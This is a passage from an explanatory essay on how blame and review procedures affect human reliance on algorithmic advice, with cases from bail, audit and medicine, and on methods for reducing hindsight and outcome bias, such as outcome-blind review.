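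Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low risk, so the recommendation probably changed something other than their predictions.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges face for visible mistakes. The public can see when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but if she sets bail that a harmless defendant can't pay, nobody finds out that he would have behaved. Suppose a crime by someone she released would be five times as bad for her as keeping a defendant in jail, and half of defendants given money bail can't pay it. In Albright's model, she should release a defendant without bail if his risk of misconduct is below 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame for a crime, that limit rises to 20%.

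The Kentucky data fit this account, but Albright did not measure what judges feared. Judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's policy, or found it easier to accept the recommendation than to give a reason for rejecting it. In another version of her abstract, Albright refers only to a change in the cost of certain decisions, which is also consistent with these explanations.

She does offer anecdotes about blame. In New York, judges routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, someone freed on low bail committed a lethal crime, and a prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment. These cases show that such blame exists, but not that it changed decisions in Kentucky.

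Albright told McKay (*Who decides?*, 2025) that some of the blame for a lenient choice "may go to the legislature". If so, a law as well as an algorithm protected the judges from blame, and a doctor using a commercial tool might have less protection.

### Auditors and managers

Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008), in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, came closer to testing the fear of review. They gave 118 audit practitioners advice from a decision aid, and varied the risk of a lawsuit and the risk that the client's internal controls were weak. The auditors relied more on the aid when either risk was high. When both were high, the threat of a lawsuit made them more aware of whether they could defend their judgment legally. They then relied on the aid more, even as they became less confident in their judgments.

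According to *Auditors & Decision Aids*, a seminar abstract about the experiment, the researchers deliberately made the aid's recommendation unrealistic. Auditors who relied on it heavily tended to believe that doing so would help them defend themselves in court. This is fairly good evidence that they used the aid to protect themselves, because the researchers varied the legal threat and asked about the motive. A reasonable wish for more help with a risky client wouldn't explain why an auditor would accept an unrealistic answer. The auditors' belief about court may be mistaken, since the judges in Anderson and colleagues' experiment gave auditors little protection for using an aid.

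Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, let some managers avoid review by following advice. They asked 143 managers from German-speaking countries to decide how many walking frames a company should produce. Each manager saw a sales forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it. The forecast was the same for everyone, and the researchers deliberately made it poor by using a method unsuited to rising sales. Managers earned more for accuracy. Anyone who missed actual sales by more than 10% had to write a justification for the board, but the researchers told some managers that they wouldn't have to if they left the forecast unchanged.

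Managers who could escape review in this way adjusted the human expert's forecast by 2.8% on average, while those who couldn't adjusted it by 5.1%. Their final forecasts were also slightly less accurate, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The exemption did not reduce adjustments among managers advised by the AI, who changed its forecast by 6.0% with the exemption and 5.2% without it.

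The result for the human expert shows directly that managers responded to the chance of avoiding review, whereas Albright had to infer such a response. The result for the AI is puzzling because the exemption was identical, so managers who only wanted to protect themselves should have used it in both cases. Aschauer and colleagues think managers doubted that their superiors would let them blame an algorithm. Managers who felt more comfortable interacting with the AI did adjust its forecast less when they had the exemption, which fits that explanation.

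But the difference between the expert and the AI was only borderline significant, and the groups with the exemption had only 23 and 33 people. The researchers had also excluded 82 managers who failed comprehension questions, apparently more of them from the groups with the exemption, so the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable. In an earlier experiment by Stout and colleagues, which Aschauer and colleagues cite, people who expected to justify their decisions preferred to delegate travel arrangements to software. Managers may therefore use software to protect themselves from blame in some settings and not in others.

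### Why judges still override

Judges often override advice, which they would rarely do if fear of blame were their main influence. Even after the Kentucky law, judges required money bail from about half of the defendants for whom the law recommended leniency. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, report that the median Kentucky judge overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it fell below its earlier level. This share changed less than Albright's figures partly because it includes people who paid bail, and some defendants released without bail after the law would presumably have paid it before.

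In Kentucky, overriding a lenient recommendation may have been the safer choice for judges. Stevenson and Doleac note a common belief that voters punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but may not notice when she jails someone harmless. A judge worried about blame would follow a lenient recommendation only if it removed much of her blame for such a crime.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) covers 38,953 bail cases and 55 judges between 2016 and 2019. When the algorithm recommended detention, 67% of defendants were released before trial, while only 12% stayed in jail when it recommended release. The 67% includes people released at any point before their case ended, so it may overstate how often judges rejected the advice at the hearing. Even so, the difference is hard to explain by fear of blame alone, because judges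 who mainly feared visible mistakes should be reluctant to reject advice to detain someone.

Fear may matter more when the public is watching. Just before competitive partisan elections, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Release decisions soon returned to normal, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. The timing suggests that scrutiny caused the change, but the motive is unclear. The judges may have feared a crime by someone they released, or simply wanted to look tough. Only 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election.

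*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, found three studies in which judges often overrode the tool's recommendations. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of the control group. The review found no evidence that judges rely too much on such tools, and it cites a later study by Stevenson and Doleac in which the tool's influence declined over time. Most of this research comes from the United States and covers only a few tools.

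High rates of overriding suggest that other motives, such as judges' views on punishment or confidence in their own assessments, are often stronger than self-protection. Self-protection may still have some effect, because the same judges might have overridden even more often without the prospect of blame.

The feared penalty may not exist either. Ozer and colleagues found that respondents blamed judges about equally for following and overriding an algorithm, and they found no effect on whether people would vote for the judge. But a judge acts on the penalty she expects. If she believes that following the algorithm is safer, as the legal scholar Surden argues, she may follow it to avoid criticism that the public wouldn't make.

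Some pressure to follow the algorithm could improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and were more likely to use relevant information it didn't have. A penalty for failed overrides wouldn't reliably separate these groups, because it discourages people who are unsure, whether or not they are right. An overconfident judge would keep overriding, while a better but more cautious one might stop.

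### Accountability for the process or the result

An organisation can hold people accountable for the results of their decisions or for how they reached them. Accountability for results doesn't have to discourage people from overriding a tool. If the panel in the drug example deducted 10 points for any failure, the doctor would expect to lose 7 points by following the tool and 3 by overriding it, so she would give the drug she thought was right.

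Judging by results works best when both kinds of mistake come to light and the reviewer looks at enough decisions for luck to even out. Sales forecasts come fairly close to meeting these conditions, because a company learns each year how much too high or too low they were. With bail decisions, one kind of mistake stays hidden, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Even frequent results don't help if the reviewer judges each one separately, like the supervisor who marks an auditor down for investigating every odd figure that proves harmless.

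Judging people on their process avoids punishing bad luck, but it can also encourage them to follow the algorithm. Kentucky judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation but not for accepting it. Suppose the doctor loses 10 points for any failure, and explaining an override takes effort worth 3 points to her. She should override only if she is more than 65% sure the tool is wrong, compared with 50% if she didn't have to explain. Aschauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Fildes and Goodwin in which forecasters made fewer and smaller adjustments when they had to explain them in writing. That improves forecasts only if the adjustments they drop are mostly bad. Requiring an explanation for either choice would remove the imbalance but add paperwork.

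The reviewer also has to reward careful reasoning rather than compliance. If an audit firm treats use of its decision aid as proof of a good process, an auditor can satisfy the firm by accepting an unrealistic recommendation, as some of the auditors in Gomaa and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. The firm would do better to check whether the auditor compared the recommendation with the other evidence and noticed that it was implausible.

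## What can a reviewer who knows the result find that an earlier check cannot?

In the invented case, a second doctor who checked the head scan before the patient went home would probably have found nothing either, and the hospital would have counted the first reading as correct. The hospital learned about the bleed only because the patient came back.

An earlier check catches a mistake only if the checker can recognise it from the file. If the system wrongly treats dizziness in a young patient as harmless, and the decision-maker and the checker believe the same, the checker will approve the mistake. The result doesn't depend on this shared assumption, so it can expose errors that nobody suspected.

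A reviewer who knows the results can also check whether a tool's stated probabilities are right, which nobody can do by looking at one scan at a time. If a tool gives 1,000 scans a 1% chance of showing a bleed and 25 turn out to have one, its figure is almost certainly too low, because chance alone would produce 25 or more bleeds less than once in 10,000 such sets. The test needs many results, since among 100 such scans, three or more bleeds would turn up about 8% of the time even if the figure was right.

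### Using results to choose cases

An emergency department can see 100,000 or more patients a year, and *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (2026) points out that following up every diagnosis may not be feasible. Many hospitals and researchers therefore use triggers, which are events that are easy to find in the records and more common after an error, such as an unplanned return visit. Software flags records that contain a trigger, and clinicians review them. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025), triggers can uncover errors that nobody reported, whereas early studies relied on known cases, such as malpractice claims, which tended to involve more harm.

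Mahajan, White and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, searched a year of records from five American children's emergency departments for three triggers: a return visit within 10 days that led to admission, a move to intensive care within 24 hours of admission, and death within 24 hours of the visit. These triggers flagged about 8,600 of roughly 388,000 visits, and the researchers examined 2,937 of them. A reviewer quickly screened each record and set aside 95% as very unlikely to involve a diagnostic error. Of the 151 records that received a detailed review, 76 contained a missed opportunity, meaning that the correct diagnosis could have been found at the first visit or that abnormal findings in the notes should have led to more tests. Just over half of these misses harmed the child.

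The yield was therefore 50% of the records reviewed in detail, but only 2.6% of all records examined. The true figure could be higher, because the quick screening may have discarded some real errors. It could be lower, because reviewers who knew the final diagnosis had to decide whether earlier findings "should" have led to more tests, a judgment prone to hindsight bias. The yield ranged from 0.6% at one hospital to 4.4% at another, which could reflect differences in care or in how strict the reviewers were. Because Mahajan and colleagues examined only flagged records, their study can't show how much better the triggers did than a random sample would have.

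None of the 112 deaths involved a missed opportunity, though with so few records the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Some of these children were already dead or being resuscitated when they arrived. The finding suggests that the worst results aren't necessarily the best place to look for errors.

A narrower trigger can have a higher yield. In *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, reviewers confirmed a missed opportunity in 39 of 82 records flagged by a trigger for dizziness, and in 31 of 104 flagged by one for abdominal pain. The researchers then used machine learning to separate errors from false alarms, with the reviewers' verdicts as the target. Reviewers had confirmed errors in about 92% of the dizziness records the algorithm selected and 93% of the abdominal pain records. The abdominal pain trigger required a later admission to hospital, so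 those reviewers probably knew that the patient had got worse. If hindsight had made them too harsh, an algorithm that matched their verdicts would also label too many records as errors.

Yields from different studies can also measure different things. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviews 100 studies of trigger tools. For the most common tool, an average of 54.5% of flagged patients had suffered an adverse event, though only 10 of the 75 studies that used the tool reported such figures. The 54.5% is not the share of flagged decisions that were wrong, because an adverse event is harm from medical care, which can include a bad reaction to a drug that the doctor was right to prescribe.

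After a trigger has flagged a case, a reviewer still has to judge it. *How to Identify Errors* (Wallace, 2023) describes a study of 6,672 emergency cases in which reviewers rated the care and also said whether they would have done something differently. They would have in 815 cases, and they rated 374 of those as errors. They found only 10 errors among the other 5,857 cases. As a screen for errors, the question had a sensitivity of 97%, but that figure mainly shows that the reviewers were consistent, because the same reviewers answered the question and rated the care. Hindsight could have influenced both answers. Reassuringly, in more than half of the 815 cases they didn't treat "I would have done it differently" as proof of an error.

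### Looking back from the harm

In a trigger search, researchers start with a visit and check what happened next. They can also start with a serious diagnosis and look back for earlier visits at which someone may have missed it. One version of this, SPADE (symptom-disease pair analysis of diagnostic error), pairs a disease with the symptoms that doctors are likely to mistake for something harmless. *Factors Associated With Potentially Missed Diagnosis of Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* applies SPADE to appendicitis.

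Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, used this approach on about 187,000 stroke admissions in nine American states. In 12.7% of them, an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous 30 days with a diagnosis unrelated to stroke. The researchers called these potential misses, though some were surely coincidences, since a person can sprain an ankle and have an unrelated stroke three weeks later. The researchers counted a miss as probable only if the earlier diagnosis was a harmless headache or dizziness, which left 1.2% of admissions.

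Newman-Toker and colleagues checked whether these visits were related to the strokes by comparing them with visits for back or abdominal pain, which strokes rarely cause. The back and abdominal pain visits were spread evenly over the 30 days before the stroke, but the headache and dizziness visits clustered in the last few days. Visits for dizziness were also 2.4 times as common as among emergency patients generally. No one could have seen this pattern by checking each patient's file before discharge. Many of the other potential misses also clustered shortly before the stroke, so the true rate of misses is probably well above 1.2%.

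The figures are of little help in judging whether any particular doctor made a bad decision. Newman-Toker and colleagues use "misdiagnosis" for any diagnosis that later proved wrong, even if no one made an error in reaching it. Probable misses made up 4% of stroke admissions among patients aged 18 to 44 but 0.6% among those over 75, and they accept that this may partly reflect sound reasoning, because strokes are rare in young people. A hospital can still act on the pattern, for example by adopting a bedside test for dizzy patients of any age. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* makes a similar point about SPADE, which measures errors on average but is hard to interpret for an individual patient.

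A larger and more recent look-back study, *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, covered about 303,000 emergency admissions of older Americans. It found a potential error in the nine days before 4.5% of them. The rate was 3.4% for brain bleeds not caused by injury and 17% for spinal abscesses. A hospital with time for only a few reviews would find more errors per case among the abscesses, but the national data included only 67 potential errors for abscesses, compared with 686 for the bleeds.

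The two methods can also work together. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* says that AI trigger tools flag many records in which nothing was wrong with the care. It proposes using SPADE as a second filter to drop cases where the patient's earlier symptoms had no plausible link to the later disease.

### Ten thousand decisions

Invented numbers show both how much results help and how much hindsight can spoil. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, meaning that a careful person with the same information would have decided differently. They turn out as follows:

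| | Wrong decisions | Sound decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended badly | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| Ended well | 60 | 9,700 | 9,760 |

Reviewers who open the 240 cases that ended badly can find up to 40 errors, or one in every six cases, whereas they can expect to find about two in 240 cases chosen at random. Reviewing bad results is therefore far more efficient, but it misses the 60 errors that ended well.

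Now suppose the reviewers know the results. They recognise all 40 errors but also wrongly fault 30% of the 200 sound decisions, so 60 of their 100 findings are false. A second group judges the same 240 cases by outcome-blind review, in which they don't see the results until they have recorded a judgment. They recognise 32 of the errors but wrongly fault 5% of the sound decisions, so 10 of their 42 findings are false.

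The gap between 5% and 30% is plausible. In the Dutch experiment, learning that the appendix had perforated made doctors more likely to find the care inadequate, by 40 percentage points.

Both groups benefited from the results, because the 240 cases were selected for their bad results. The outcome-blind group shows that a hospital can use a result to choose a case without showing that result to the reviewer, as long as it mixes in enough cases that ended well to stop reviewers guessing. The drawback is that this group missed eight errors. Some of these may be like the faint smear on the head scan, which the panel found because the later scan showed them where to look.

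Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the hospital does with the findings. If they go on doctors' records, avoiding 50 false findings should easily outweigh missing eight errors. An engineer who wants examples of bleeds that the tool overlooked should use the later scans to find every one, because she isn't judging anyone's skill.

### Results that nobody sees

When a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes it as the lack of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on the problem by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*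 (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and social media moderation.

A bank that reviews only the loans that went bad will find some it shouldn't have made, but never an application it should have approved. If it learns from those reviews alone, it will become stricter each year, and its records won't show when it has become too strict. Similarly, a court that reviews only crimes committed by people it released won't find the defendants it should not have detained.

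A reviewer can estimate how refused applicants would have fared by looking at similar applicants who got loans. But applicants with similar records may have seemed different to the loan officer, who may have refused one because he contradicted himself in the interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* raises this difficulty for judges, who may see things in court that aren't in the data.

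The problem can remain even when the records are complete. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here. If every officer refuses applicants of a certain kind, the data contain no results for those applicants. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases in which experts consistently decide the same way. That may help a developer build a better model, but it's less useful to a reviewer looking for errors, because a mistake that all the experts share would look like consistency.

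Comparing decision-makers gives better evidence. Suppose a bank assigns applicants to two loan officers at random, 1,000 to each. The stricter officer approves 600, and 24 of them default. The more lenient one approves 800, and 48 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would have approved, his extra 200 loans account for the extra 24 defaults. Applicants whom only the lenient officer would accept therefore default about 12% of the time, and the bank can decide whether the strict officer is right to refuse them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea formally, though it calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. The subtraction would be meaningless if, for example, one officer were lenient towards small businesses and the other towards homebuyers. The method also can't estimate how often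 the 200 applicants in each group whom both officers would refuse would have defaulted.

A bank could learn about those applicants by lending to a few of them at random and accepting some losses, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random to learn what they would do.

### Errors that end well and results that come late

The 60 wrong decisions that ended well do leave results, but nothing distinguishes them from the 9,700 sound ones. A reviewer opening those cases at random would have to read about 163 to find one error, compared with six among the cases that ended badly, and would be unlikely to continue for long.

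Reviewing mostly bad outcomes can give a misleading picture of an AI tool. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, point out that missed diagnoses routinely lead to a review, while correct ones rarely do. In their made-up example, a tool used on 4,000 patients leads clinicians to find 100 cancers they would have missed without it, and to miss 40 they would have found. If reviews document 80% of the misses the tool causes and 1% of the cancers it helps find, the files will contain 32 harmful uses and one helpful one. A hospital that relied on those files might withdraw a tool that was helping its patients. Lehner and Yeo add that hindsight bias makes this worse, because experts reviewing a miss tend to think they would have got it right without the tool.

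Some errors leave evidence even when they end well. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't, as when a patient is about to go home with a bleed missed on his scan and a nurse notices that he is confused. The hospital could treat this as a warning about its scan reading or as proof that its safeguards work. Because the patient was fine, it may wrongly choose the second interpretation.

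Near misses can also trigger a review. Suppose 20 of the 60 wrong decisions that ended well led to near misses, as did 100 of the sound ones. Reviewing those 120 cases would uncover errors at the same rate as reviewing the bad results, without waiting for someone to be harmed. The hospital would have to rely on staff to report near misses, and they may be reluctant if a report leads to blame.

Bad results can also arrive too late to be useful. It may take years for a borrower to default or a missed lung tumour to be discovered. By then, the doctor may have left and the developer may have replaced the software. Any deadline reviewers set is a compromise. Newman-Toker and colleagues looked back 30 days, so they would not have counted a stroke that came 31 days after a misdiagnosed headache. A longer period would include more such cases but also more coincidences, because unrelated visits continue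 at a steady rate.

### Checking beforehand instead

Prior approval avoids many of these problems. A reviewer who must approve each of the 10,000 decisions judges without hindsight, sees the refused loans as well as the approved ones, and can stop harm that a later reviewer can only document. If she catches half of the wrong decisions of each kind, she will prevent up to 20 bad results and find 30 errors that a review of bad results would miss.

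However, she has to check 10,000 cases instead of 240, and only one in 100 is wrong. If she wrongly objects to 5% of the sound decisions, the same rate as the outcome-blind reviewers, she will hold up 495 of them, and about 91% of her objections will be mistaken. The figure for the outcome-blind reviewers was 24%, because errors were much more common in the cases they started with.

Catching half of the errors may also be optimistic. In the clip experiment that the NTSB cites, viewers missed more than half of the hazards when hazards were rare. Someone who approves a system's decisions all day and finds almost all of them sound has good reason to trust the system and stop checking. A later reviewer can also trust the system too much, but a bad result gives her a reason to doubt it.

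Hospitals have tried both kinds of check on antibiotics, which doctors often prescribe unnecessarily. *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals* (Anderson, Watson and colleagues, 2019) compared them in four North Carolina hospitals. Two hospitals used early approval by a pharmacist for six months and then switched to a review after about three days of treatment, while the other two did the reverse. The researchers wanted pharmacists to approve each prescription before the first dose, but hospital leaders thought doctors would not accept that, so patients could have one dose before the pharmacist decided. This made the early check weaker than true prior approval.

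Pharmacists judged 20% of prescriptions inappropriate at the early check and 41% at the later one. The later reviewers had more information because laboratory cultures, which can show what bacteria a patient has, were available for 53% of patients by then, compared with 28% at the early check. Overall antibiotic use fell by about 4% from the year before during the periods of later review, but not during the periods of early approval.

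The early pharmacist was asking whether to start the treatment and the later one whether to continue it, so the doubling doesn't mean that pharmacists found twice as many bad decisions. A strong antibiotic may be a sensible choice before the cultures come back and inappropriate three days later, when they show that the patient doesn't need it. Hindsight may have added to the difference if some pharmacists judged the original prescription by the culture results, and nobody double-checked their verdicts. Doctors followed the later advice in full 54% of the time, compared with 64% for the early advice. Of the 80 doctors who answered a survey question about avoiding the pharmacist, 25 admitted choosing a different antibiotic at least once to do so.

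Other studies disagree about which check works better. *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship* (2014) followed one academic hospital that moved from prior approval to later review. Antibiotic use had been falling before the change and rose afterwards, and patients stayed in hospital longer. But the hospital had also lifted its restrictions on many drugs while reviewing only three, so less checking, rather than later checking, may explain the results. Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing*, found only a slight rise after large urban hospitals dropped prior approval, and it could have been due to chance. Anderson and colleagues cite a trial in which later review reduced antibiotic use, but inappropriate initial treatment was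 more common than under prior approval. This would be expected if prior approval prevents bad initial prescriptions and later review stops treatment from going on too long.

These studies compared different patients in different periods, so they can't show which errors only early or only late reviewers would have caught. They also concern ordinary prescriptions, so they don't show how far an early checker would defer to a system's advice. An experimenter could test both by giving one group of reviewers the files as they stood when the decision was made, including the system's advice, and another group the same files with the results added. The experiments on emergency care came close to this, but the doctors who read the cases without an outcome knew they were grading care already given, whereas an approver has a patient waiting and must decide whether to hold him back.

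## Which review procedures reduce the distortion, and what do they cost?

The remedy that requires the fewest resources is to tell reviewers to ignore the result. Organisations already do this. A 2019 brief by Colorado's probation service on Baron and Hershey's experiments advises staff who review cases to consider what people knew at the time before commenting on their decisions.

Instructions to ignore the outcome often achieve little. Fischhoff's readers overestimated the likelihood of the reported ending almost as much when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't been told it. In The Jury Expert, Matt Groebe describes a similar result from an experiment about a railway company that kept running trains despite an order to stop. Participants who read that a train had then crashed were told to set the crash aside, but they still put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared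 with 34% among those who hadn't read about it.

The wording of an instruction may affect how well it works. Clarkson, Emby and Watt (2002), in *Debiasing the Outcome Effect*, tested several instructions in an invented lawsuit against an auditor. A warning that the outcome could bias the evaluation helped only slightly. The outcome's effect on judgments shrank significantly when the instruction stressed that judging by the outcome is unsound, or that the evaluation was a serious matter. Diamond and Casper, in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, found in a price-fixing case that jurors were more likely to follow an instruction when it was explained. That makes sense if many people believe results should count, as most of the online participants in the bypass experiment did, because an unexplained instruction gives them no reason to change their minds.

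Kadous (2001), in *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases*, tried to correct a different mistake. She suspected that jurors feel bad when they hear about investors' losses and then treat that feeling as a sign that the auditor did something wrong. Jurors who received an instruction discrediting the feeling as evidence showed no outcome effect, and they paid more attention to the quality of the audit. An instruction that only made jurors more lenient would not have increased their attention to audit quality.

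### Students and forensic professionals

Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, tested an instruction on 52 psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who worked with offenders. Participants read half a page about a young man who had served a sentence for murdering his mother, and rated his risk of reoffending at the time of his release from 0 to 100. Some also read that he later committed a violent offence. Others read this too, but with an instruction to disregard it because nobody could have known it at the time. The average ratings were:

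| | Not told what happened | Told he reoffended | Told, and asked to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 78 | 64 |
| Professionals | 45 | 50 | 45 |

The instruction removed about two-thirds of the shift in the students' judgments, and the rest could be due to chance. But students who learned of the offence without getting the instruction may have assumed they were meant to take the offence into account. A hospital panel normally knows it should judge the doctor by what she knew at the time, so a reminder might help it less than the instruction helped the students.

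Weber and colleagues found no significant hindsight bias among the professionals, and suggest that training and regular scrutiny of their work may protect them. The groups were too small to establish this. The paper's regression figures imply a shift of 5 points among the professionals, with a margin of error of about 15. That shift was 17 points smaller than the students', but the margin of error on the difference is about 19. The experiment also used only one case.

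An instruction takes almost no effort to give, but the risk is that both the organisation and the reviewer then believe it has dealt with the problem.

### Asking how else it could have ended

If a reviewer has settled on one explanation of the result, having to explain how the case could have ended differently may help her recover some of the facts her explanation left out.

In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) asked 194 neuropsychologists to read a case history and estimate the probability of three diagnoses. Some first learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct. Roese and Vohs, who call the participants physicians, report that those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias, but still some.

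The approach may also work on judges. Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1997), in *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, gave 157 American judges an audit case and tried two ways of reducing the bias. One brought the judges' ratings back to about the level given by judges who didn't know the outcome. That level is the right target, because ratings above it would be too lenient. Roese and Vohs cite the experiment as support for considering alternatives. Schill and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment on judges as a failure, but this may be the same study, described by its less successful method.

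Asking people for too many alternative outcomes increases hindsight bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, gave 79 students a version of Fischhoff's passage about the Gurkhas. Students who read no ending put a given side's chance of winning at 48% on average. Those who learned that this side had won put it at 58%, and those who also had to list ten ways the other side could have won put it at 68%. This last group listed about nine, found it hard, and apparently concluded from the difficulty that the other side had little chance.

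Students who had to list only two ways gave an average of 54%. That is closer to the judgment made without an ending, but with about 20 students in each group, the four-point improvement could easily be chance. The experiment shows that demanding ten alternatives increases the bias, but it doesn't show that asking for two helps. A later paper, *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003), reports that the bias also grew when people had to list 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have turned out differently. It did not grow among those who blamed the difficulty of listing them on their own lack of knowledge.

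Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three alternatives. Before rating the doctor, each panel member could write down one or two reasons why a man with the same fall, headache and scan might have stayed well. This takes a few minutes and should reduce hindsight bias more than outcome bias.

### Written reasons and independent experts

In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) tested whether a clear record of the reasons for a decision protects the person who made it. They asked 89 audit seniors, who supervise junior auditors, to rate Sam, a fictional junior who noticed an inconsistency in a client's revenue and went over budget to investigate it. Sam found a misstatement in one version and an innocent explanation in the other.

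The seniors rated Sam 3.26 on average, on a scale from -5 to 5, when he found a misstatement and 1.65 when he didn't, though he had done the same work for the same reasons. A note in the budget file explaining why he had investigated made no detectable difference to this gap, but it did make the seniors more likely to see the extra hours as a normal cost of the audit when he had found nothing. The note may have been a weak test, because all the seniors read that Sam's extra procedures had caused the overspending. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that consulting the supervisor beforehand also did little to protect the junior.

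The researchers say that the seniors penalised Sam for finding nothing, but his average rating was still above "met expectations". He lost credit, which could matter if juniors compete for promotion.

A court can ask an independent expert to assess the decision, so that jurors don't have to rely on their own sense of what was reasonable. Grenier, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of independent expert recommendations on juror judgments of auditor negligence*, found that a court-appointed expert's recommendation moved jurors towards his view, depending on how credible they found him. Whether the auditors had consulted a specialist affected jurors' judgments when the expert cleared the auditors, but not when he found them negligent.

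The expert may also be biased, since he normally knows that the audited company collapsed. If jurors accept his finding of negligence without weighing the facts, his bias will affect the verdict, which is a serious drawback. His opinion would be more useful to the court if he assessed the audit file before learning what happened to the company.

### Hearing about the harm later

In an ordinary American civil trial, jurors hear about the defendant's conduct and the plaintiff's injuries together. They are supposed to use the injuries only to set damages, but *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (Greene, 2009) reports that mock jurors also used the severity of an injury to decide whether the defendant was liable. A court can split the trial so that jurors decide on liability before they hear how bad the harm was.

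Groebe tested this with a written version of the drawbridge case. Among students who decided in advance whether a city should have to employ a bridge operator, 41% said yes. Among mock jurors who learned that a flood had destroyed a bakery and heard the full extent of the damage, 95% found the city liable. When the trial was split, so that jurors knew there had been a flood but not how bad it was, 54% found it liable.

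Groebe concludes in The Jury Expert that splitting the trial eliminated hindsight bias, because the difference between 54% and 41% was not statistically significant. There could still be a real difference, and the article doesn't include the group sizes needed to judge how large it might be. The three groups also gave similar estimates of the probability of a preventable flood, so full knowledge of the damage seems to have changed the verdicts mainly through something other than perceived risk. That would make the effect closer to outcome bias than to hindsight bias.

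Jurors in a split trial can also imagine the harm for themselves. In a second experiment, Groebe had some jurors read about a minor flood and describe the most likely damage to the bakery, while others read about a disastrous flood in Nashville and described the worst possible damage. All of them judged liability without being told the actual damage. The city lost in 52% of cases in the first group and 76% in the second.

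Splitting a trial can save money, because nobody has to argue about damages if the defendant wins on liability. Landes (1993), in *Sequential Versus Unitary Trials*, concluded that splitting lowers the expected cost of litigation for both sides. But plaintiffs win less often in split trials, and one reader of Groebe's article objected that this favors defendants. Groebe replied that juries in split trials award higher damages when they find the defendant liable. Splitting also doesn't always keep the two questions separate. In *The Impact of Jury Instructions on the Fusion of Liability and Compensatory Damages*, instructions reduced the influence of the defendant's conduct on the size of the award, but splitting the decisions did not.

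When the severity of an injury is evidence about the care, jurors in a split trial don't hear that evidence unless the court admits it. A hospital panel reviewing a missed bleed usually loses less evidence when the outcome is withheld, and it can learn that the patient had a bleed without learning whether he died.

### Keeping the result from the reviewer

Outcome-blind review goes further and withholds the result altogether at first. Most of the evidence for it comes from experiments that tested its central idea, such as Brownback and Kuhn's, in which some principals chose their punishments before they learned the result. For an assisted decision such as the doctor's, a hospital could proceed as follows:

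1. A clerk who will not judge the case copies the file as it stood when the patient left. It includes the images and notes, the tool's version and settings, its output as the doctor saw it, her decision, and the reasons she wrote down at the time.
2. He removes later entries and anything else that hints at the result, such as an incident number.
3. He mixes the file with similar cases that ended well, prepared in the same way.
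4. Each reviewer works alone. She rates the decision, explains the rating, and estimates how likely a bleed was given the file. The hospital then locks her answers.
5. The hospital tells her the result.
6. She may change her rating, but the first one stays on file beside the new one, with her reason for the change.

The clerk should leave out any explanation the doctor wrote after the patient came back, because knowing the result may have changed the doctor's memory. Reviewers can read it after recording their first rating.

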